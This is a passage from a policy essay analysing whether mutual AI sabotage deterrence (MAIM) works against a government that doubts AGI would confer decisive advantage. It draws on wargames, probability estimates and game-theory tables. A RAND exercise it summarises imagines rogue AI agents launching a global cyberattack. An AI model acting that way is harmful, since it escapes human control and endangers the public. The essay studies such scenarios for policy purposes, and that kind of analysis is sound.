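In the scenario, China has reasons to believe its rival could gain a decisive advantage, because progress is fast, the gap is plain, and Chinese spies are good enough to steal the leading model. If the same events took ten years instead of two, it would be much less obvious when China should become convinced. The scenario also predicts that companies will use their best systems internally for months before the public knows about them, so a government that relied on published models would recognize the advantage later. The real China has so far behaved more calmly. In late 2026 it was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy, while in the scenario it was smuggling them.

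According to a teaching guide, *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This makes the scenario more carefully considered than one person's guess, but the scenario and the games are not independent evidence, because early games helped shape the scenario and later games have started from it. If both assume that China will recognise the danger, their agreement adds little evidence that it will.

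The scenario itself could have alarmed Chinese readers, since its website is accessible in China without special software. Some Chinese writers treated it as a serious forecast, while others called it alarmist or a kind of science fiction, and many of their posts attracted few readers. Online commentary is a poor guide to what officials think, but it suggests that a detailed account of how a lead could become decisive does not persuade every reader.

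### Players who brought their own doubts

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to testing doubt about decisive advantage, because the players argue about what AGI would change. The players advise an imaginary American president during a crisis, and a facilitator acts as national security adviser. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of runs in the hundreds by now. The players also resemble real decision-makers more than hobbyists do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and specialists.

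The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support. The Americans therefore had to decide how dangerous a rival's crash programme was, a position that MAIM's critics usually give to China.

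After the news, participants still debated whether the technical claims were true and how exactly it would harm the United States if China developed AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first developer a lasting advantage. Their estimates of how much time they had to respond depended on how they defined AGI.

Players who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, urgent enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. This is some of the best evidence that doubt weakens the will to act, because the players disagreed despite having received the same briefing. But an aggressive response need not mean sabotage,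 and players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some hawkish players may also have adopted the belief that suited the policy they already preferred.

Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China, while those who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Chinese officials who feared only an AI accident might likewise prefer a bargain to an attack.

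In another RAND exercise, the basis for the *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency", rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. A state that doubts AGI would bring decisive advantage might exploit this confusion to slow a rival without being blamed, though such sabotage would not deter.

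None of these exercises seems to have included a team told to expect gradual progress and dismiss the idea of decisive advantage. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project. This would test MAIM's central assumption more directly than a game about a race does. To measure the effect of doubt, the organisers would need to run the exercise many times, give some teams a sceptical briefing and others an alarming one, and then give them all the same ambiguous intelligence. They could record which teams attacked, and whether the sceptical teams changed their minds while an attack could still work.

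### Delaney's three steps

In a December 2025 review of the arguments for and against MAIM, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect disempowerment, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. These figures are consistent with his and Wildeford's earlier argument that mutual sabotage probably would not work.

He defines disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. An American lead of a week would not be enough, because the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities. He thinks a country far enough ahead could use its AI to interfere with rival programmes, though nuclear weapons might still protect China. He settles on 70% because he expects China to understand AI much better as the technology becomes more capable, though its establishment may still find talk of decisive advantage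 too futuristic. The figure is a forecast of what China will come to believe, so signs of doubt in 2026 do not refute it.

Delaney counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. His list begins with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut datacentre cables. It goes on to assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear weapons used either against AI infrastructure or high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks the attacks later on the list are much less likely than the earlier ones, and that how far China goes will depend on how convinced it is.

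China would have a strong motive for sabotage, because most states put their sovereignty first and the United States has sometimes sought to change foreign governments. But even an invincible United States might decide that overthrowing China's government was not worth the trouble. China might also fear retaliation, expect to keep up, or never find a clear moment to act. Delaney does not think the lack of a clear moment would prevent deterrence, since NATO countries deter Russian jets without saying exactly when they would shoot one down. His estimate is no higher than 60% because starting such attacks may be "psychologically and institutionally difficult" even when the logic is sound.

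He thinks the United States would probably back down if China attacked, because American voters have little interest in dominating the world and would strongly prefer to avoid a nuclear war. China might also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, which could make the armed forces afraid to use them. But hawks might see backing down as weakness, and the project might survive in hardened underground datacentres.

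### What doubt does to the estimate

Delaney's combined figure of about 25% leaves 75% for the three ways the argument can fail. How that 75% divides changes a great deal if only the first probability is lower:

| Outcome | China's chance of expecting disempowerment is 70% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| China expects it but does not carry out such attacks | 28% | 20% | 8% |
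| China attacks and the United States carries on | 17% | 12% | 5% |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 25% | 18% | 7% |

Even on Delaney's own figures, doubt in Beijing is the most likely reason for failure, narrowly ahead of a frightened China that holds back.

The table keeps the other two probabilities at 60%, which may be too high if China is only just convinced. China would probably stick to milder attacks, which are less likely to cause a six-month delay, and Washington would be more likely to think it was bluffing. If both probabilities fell to 40% when the first was 20%, the chance that the United States would back down would be about 3%.

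The original calculation leaves out the chance that China would sabotage the project effectively even if it doubted that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. If that chance is 10%, and the chance that the United States would then back down is still 60%, the 7% in the last column rises to 12%, but Delaney's own 25% rises only to 27%. The omission matters a good deal only to someone who doesn't expect China to be alarmed.

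The 25% is also not quite the probability that deterrence will work, because Delaney's second step requires an actual attack. A perfect deterrent would stop the United States from racing before anyone attacked, a possibility he mentions but does not give a probability. His figures also imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, whether or not the United States then backs down. He therefore considers sabotage considerably more likely to slow the project than to persuade its owners to stop.

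All three probabilities are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney multiplies them as if they were largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If each could reasonably be 15 percentage points higher or lower, the combined figure ranges from 11% to 48%. If the first is fixed at 20%, for a rival that will probably never be convinced, and only the other two vary, the range is 4% to 11%, with the upper end reflecting optimistic guesses about China's resolve and America's caution.

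## Changing the deterrent to work on a doubting power

Most proposals for improving MAIM would help an alarmed government see a rival's project earlier or stop it more reliably. A doubting power lacks a motive, so a repair has to supply one or work without it. The main options differ in what they ask the doubting power to believe and in who has to act first:

| Option | What the doubting power must believe | Who must act first |
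|---|---|---|
| Red lines at chip production or large datacentres | Computing on this scale is worth limiting before anyone has shown the danger | The doubting power, which must accept the same limit |
| Inspection | Seeing into the rival's project is worth opening its own | Each government, by overseeing its own companies |
| Ambiguous threats and small attacks | Some AI projects would justify serious sabotage | The doubting power |
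| A treaty with enforcement | A halt is worth more than the AI it gives up | The United States and China together |
| International control of computing power | A shared organisation would protect it better than its own datacentres | A coalition of smaller powers |
| Sharing evidence of fast takeoff | The evidence is honest | Whoever holds the evidence |
| Protecting the project and threatening retaliation | An attack would fail or cost too much | The racing power |

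### Earlier red lines

Fully autonomous recursion comes late and is hard to see from outside. In MIRI's analysis, Abecassis suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres, which he thinks a rival could monitor and deny in practice. The threat would then aim to prevent advanced AI altogether instead of steering developers away from the riskiest methods, and everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits.

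An early attack is more likely to work, but that isn't enough to make a doubting power attack. In the threshold model, the attacker loses 20 units by carrying out sabotage. Even if sabotage were certain to succeed, it would be worthwhile only at a belief in decisive advantage above 0.16, so a doubter at 0.1 would still hold back. The doubter would act if its own loss fell below 14.5 units. Trade restrictions on chips or the materials for making them might keep that loss low enough, but missile strikes on a chip factory would not.

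A country that drew this line would also be held to it. China is trying to become independent in advanced chips, and if it threatened American chip production, it would invite the same threat against its own factories. An alarmed government might accept this, but one that expects AI to spread through its economy over decades would be risking an industry it wants in order to stop a danger it thinks unlikely.

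Limits on hardware also become less effective over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years and 14 in six. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the computing threshold at which a policy stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how to police research as well as chips. But a research team is much easier to hide than a datacentre, so a government that took five years to change its mind might find that the hardware limit it could monitor was no longer much use.

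### Inspection and the circularity objection

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. The only solution he finds is to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented, that states would resist the blackmail, and that any transparency won this way would need very close scrutiny. A doubting power is unlikely to try it, since a government that won't attack a foreign AI project is unlikely to attack a power grid in order to inspect one.

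Each state could instead start by inspecting its own AI industry. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which two states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then decide repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat. A state that can't monitor its own companies can't prove that it is complying. RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, audits of facilities and incident reporting. A government might want all of these to deal with hacking agents or AI-assisted crime, even if it thought AI would never make anyone dominant. Neither state has to threaten the other to begin, which avoids the circularity.

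The doubting power still has to agree to let foreigners use the information its own regulators collect. In RAND's model, the rival that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is feasible. A sceptic may well be that rival, since it has commercial secrets to protect and expects to learn little of importance in return. RAND suggests reducing the burden with technical assistance, shared monitoring systems and hardware that can demonstrate compliance without exposing sensitive information. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states won't rush into verification without a strong cause, and they expect deterrence to provide one. With a doubting power, making inspection easy and unobtrusive seems more likely to work than trying to supply a stronger cause.

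### Ambiguous threats and small attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja would let a state begin with vague red lines and use escalating acts of sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort". A sceptical government might like the vagueness because it would let officials postpone a question they haven't settled. But ambiguity works best when only part of the threat is ambiguous. Abecassis uses Taiwan as his example of deterrence. Beijing doesn't know exactly how the United States would respond to an invasion, but both governments know what an invasion is. A doubting power would be vague about both the forbidden act and its own response.

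If the punishment is 50 units, the racing power in the earlier model goes ahead with a recursion unless it thinks an attack is at least 87% likely. Vague threats will rarely make it that sure. They are more likely to work if the racing power can fall back on the slower method, which is worth 60 units and which nobody would attack. With the same punishment, a 35% chance of attack is then enough to deter it from a recursion. A rival whose views were unknown might make an attack seem that likely, though a known sceptic probably could not.

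Small attacks meant as warnings are easy to misread. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants thought the carrier was moving to a safer position from which to start fighting. A racing power could just as easily mistake a warning about recursion for a competitor's attempt to slow it down, or for the start of a larger attack.

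The doubting power could add a private message to its sabotage, admitting responsibility and naming the research it wants stopped. This would give up one advantage that Hendrycks and Khoja claim for MAIM, that sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. Anonymous sabotage may still obstruct the research, but it can't work as a warning unless the racing power knows who is responsible, and then the racing power can retaliate.

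### Agreements to keep projects vulnerable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers how governments could make a standoff based on sabotage more stable. Each side needs to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, with enough time to do both before a rival could break out, meaning advance secretly beyond the permitted level. For visibility, the agenda cites the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. To lengthen the breakout time, countries could dismantle datacentres or chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments interfere. One of the agenda's research questions is what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

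Reliable sabotage with small losses would appeal to a doubting power. If it worked 90% of the time at a loss of 4 units, it would be worthwhile even for a government that saw no chance of a decisive advantage, because the expected benefit of preventing a bearable lead would be 4.5 units. But the threat would then not depend on how dangerous a project was. A racing power that expected sabotage of any successful project would gain nothing by choosing safer research, and it would have good reason to refuse the arrangement.

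Under a plan for multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few secure facilities, where both it and the member states could monitor the work and halt it. The means of halting it would range from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. Countries that don't lead in AI, such as France and the United Kingdom, could start the coalition and announce in advance roughly what would make them intervene. Common rules might discourage members from stopping a project for commercial reasons. But a sceptical great power would have to hand over its best datacentres to guard against something it doesn't expect, and the founders would have few ways to make it join.

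### A treaty with enforcement

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research and check on it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project.

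Such a treaty would make sabotage easier to justify, because a state that attacked a banned project would be enforcing a rule that many others had accepted. It could also share the blame with them, as Kennedy wanted to do with Moscow in 1963. A member might then help with enforcement to uphold the treaty or support its allies, even if it had doubts about the particular project.

But the doubting power would first have to sign the agreement, and it would give up a lot by doing so. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so China would have to stop training new models on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt. They hope some governments will support one because they worry about unemployment, misuse or geopolitical instability, even if they don't fear misaligned AI.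 A sceptical government could share these worries and still prefer milder remedies.

They would therefore build up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could be an early stage, though it has no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

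A sceptic may also distrust the motive for a treaty. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* observes that Cold War arms control rested on a shared interest in preventing human annihilation. It warns that the language of arms control could disguise constraints that preserve existing technological gaps. If Chinese officials don't believe in the danger, they will look for another reason Americans want a halt.

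### Is mutual restraint rational for a doubter?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root (2026), by contrast, starts *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes worsen the outcome. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which a rival that doubts decisive advantage may not take seriously.

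A small example can test how far the two governments have to agree. In each row, the numbers show what one year of each outcome is worth to that government:

| Government | Both hold back | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced that a race risks disaster | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Doubts decisive advantage but fears accidents | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Sees AI as an ordinary industry | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

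The convinced government will hold back if it is reasonably confident that its rival will too. The government that fears accidents will hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Martin and Kelly's conclusion can hold for both governments, even though they disagree about the stakes, because each only has to prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

The conclusion fails for the government that sees AI as an ordinary industry. That government does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and a rival that is convinced AGI would give a decisive advantage will race too if it knows this. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other is constrained. That confidence matters a great deal to the first two governments, but the one that sees AI as an ordinary industry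 would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

If the convinced government paid the doubting one 3 units a year, joint restraint would be worth 7 units a year to each, and both would prefer it to a race. The doubter could also take the money and race in secret, which would be worth 11 units a year until its rival caught it and 6 a year afterwards. If detection took a year, the doubter would gain 4 units by cheating and then lose 1 each year, so it would do better to comply only if it expected the arrangement to last more than four years beyond the point of detection. If detection took three months, it would need to expect only a little over one year beyond that point.

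RAND finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. This is less of a problem with a doubting power, which expects AI to develop slowly and so expects a long future in which it could lose the payments if it cheats.

The United States might not need an agreement before slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances so closely. Limits on American computing power or automated research would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place and argues that the United States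 should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Neither approach requires Beijing to believe in superintelligence, because a country that wants AI for economic growth can respond to pressure on that growth.

### Persuading the doubting power

The most direct fix is to show the doubting power evidence that takeoff could be fast and decisive. Persuasion could create the fear that MAIM assumes, but it doesn't determine what a frightened government will do.

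In the threshold model, a government that raises its belief to 0.8 expects to lose 81 units. Sabotage that works half the time leaves it 20.5 units better off. If it could instead start a crash programme that would use up 10 units and have a 40% chance of keeping it close enough to avoid the loss, it would be 22.4 units better off and would rather race. If a shortage of chips cut the programme's chance to 20%, racing would gain only 6.2 units and the government would prefer sabotage. It could also do both. The same evidence may therefore lead a government to race if it is a strong competitor, but to sabotage its rival if it is a weak one.

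The strong competitor would start its crash programme once its belief passed 0.21, but sabotage wouldn't be worthwhile until 0.37. Evidence that raises its belief to between those figures makes the race more dangerous without making the threat of sabotage credible. Above 0.37, the threat deters only if the racing power has time to stop and knows that its rival has changed its mind.

Reports of accidents are probably safer to share than reports of acceleration, though they do less to show that a lead would be decisive. A government that learns foreign laboratories can't control their models has reason to worry about its own, and a crash programme looks less attractive. The obvious response to learning that a foreign laboratory has doubled its pace of research is to hurry.

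The racing power could offer reassurance along with the evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, partly because adversaries might take extreme preventive action over a danger that never becomes real. Mazarr likewise proposes combining mutual restraint and assurance with resilience, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Successful reassurance would make an attack less likely by reducing the rival's fear, but it would also weaken MAIM, which depends on that fear.

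### Rejecting mutual vulnerability

The racing power may prefer to protect its project as well as possible and promise to retaliate against saboteurs, rather than improve the deterrent by leaving the project exposed. This strategy doesn't require the two governments to agree about superintelligence, and it works particularly well against a doubting power, which has little to gain from an attack. If sabotage works half the time, the racing power can deter a doubter at 0.1 by making it lose more than 7.25 units for attacking, compared with 40.5 for a believer at 0.8. If protection cuts the chance of success to one in five, the figures fall to 2.9 and 16.2. The doubter would then give up even a small cyberattack that left it 5 units worse off.

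The threat to retaliate for sabotage is also easier to justify against a sceptic. Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. A government that doesn't expect its rival to dominate anyone can hardly make that argument in good faith, so other countries might well see its sabotage as an attack on a competitor's industry.

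Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening a project in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A rival that is confident the leader won't gain a decisive advantage may not mind, but protection could weaken that confidence if the rival had counted on copying the leader. Suppose tighter security against theft raised the probability it gives to a decisive advantage from 0.1 to 0.3, while the datacentres remained exposed. Its expected loss would rise from 14.5 to 33.5 units, and sabotage that still worked 60% of the time would become barely worthwhile. A racing power that hardened its project would be safer if it protected its datacentres before its secrets, or both at once.

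It would also have to accept the other dangers of the project. Closing a laboratory to foreign governments makes inspection harder and removes a possible outside check on safety.
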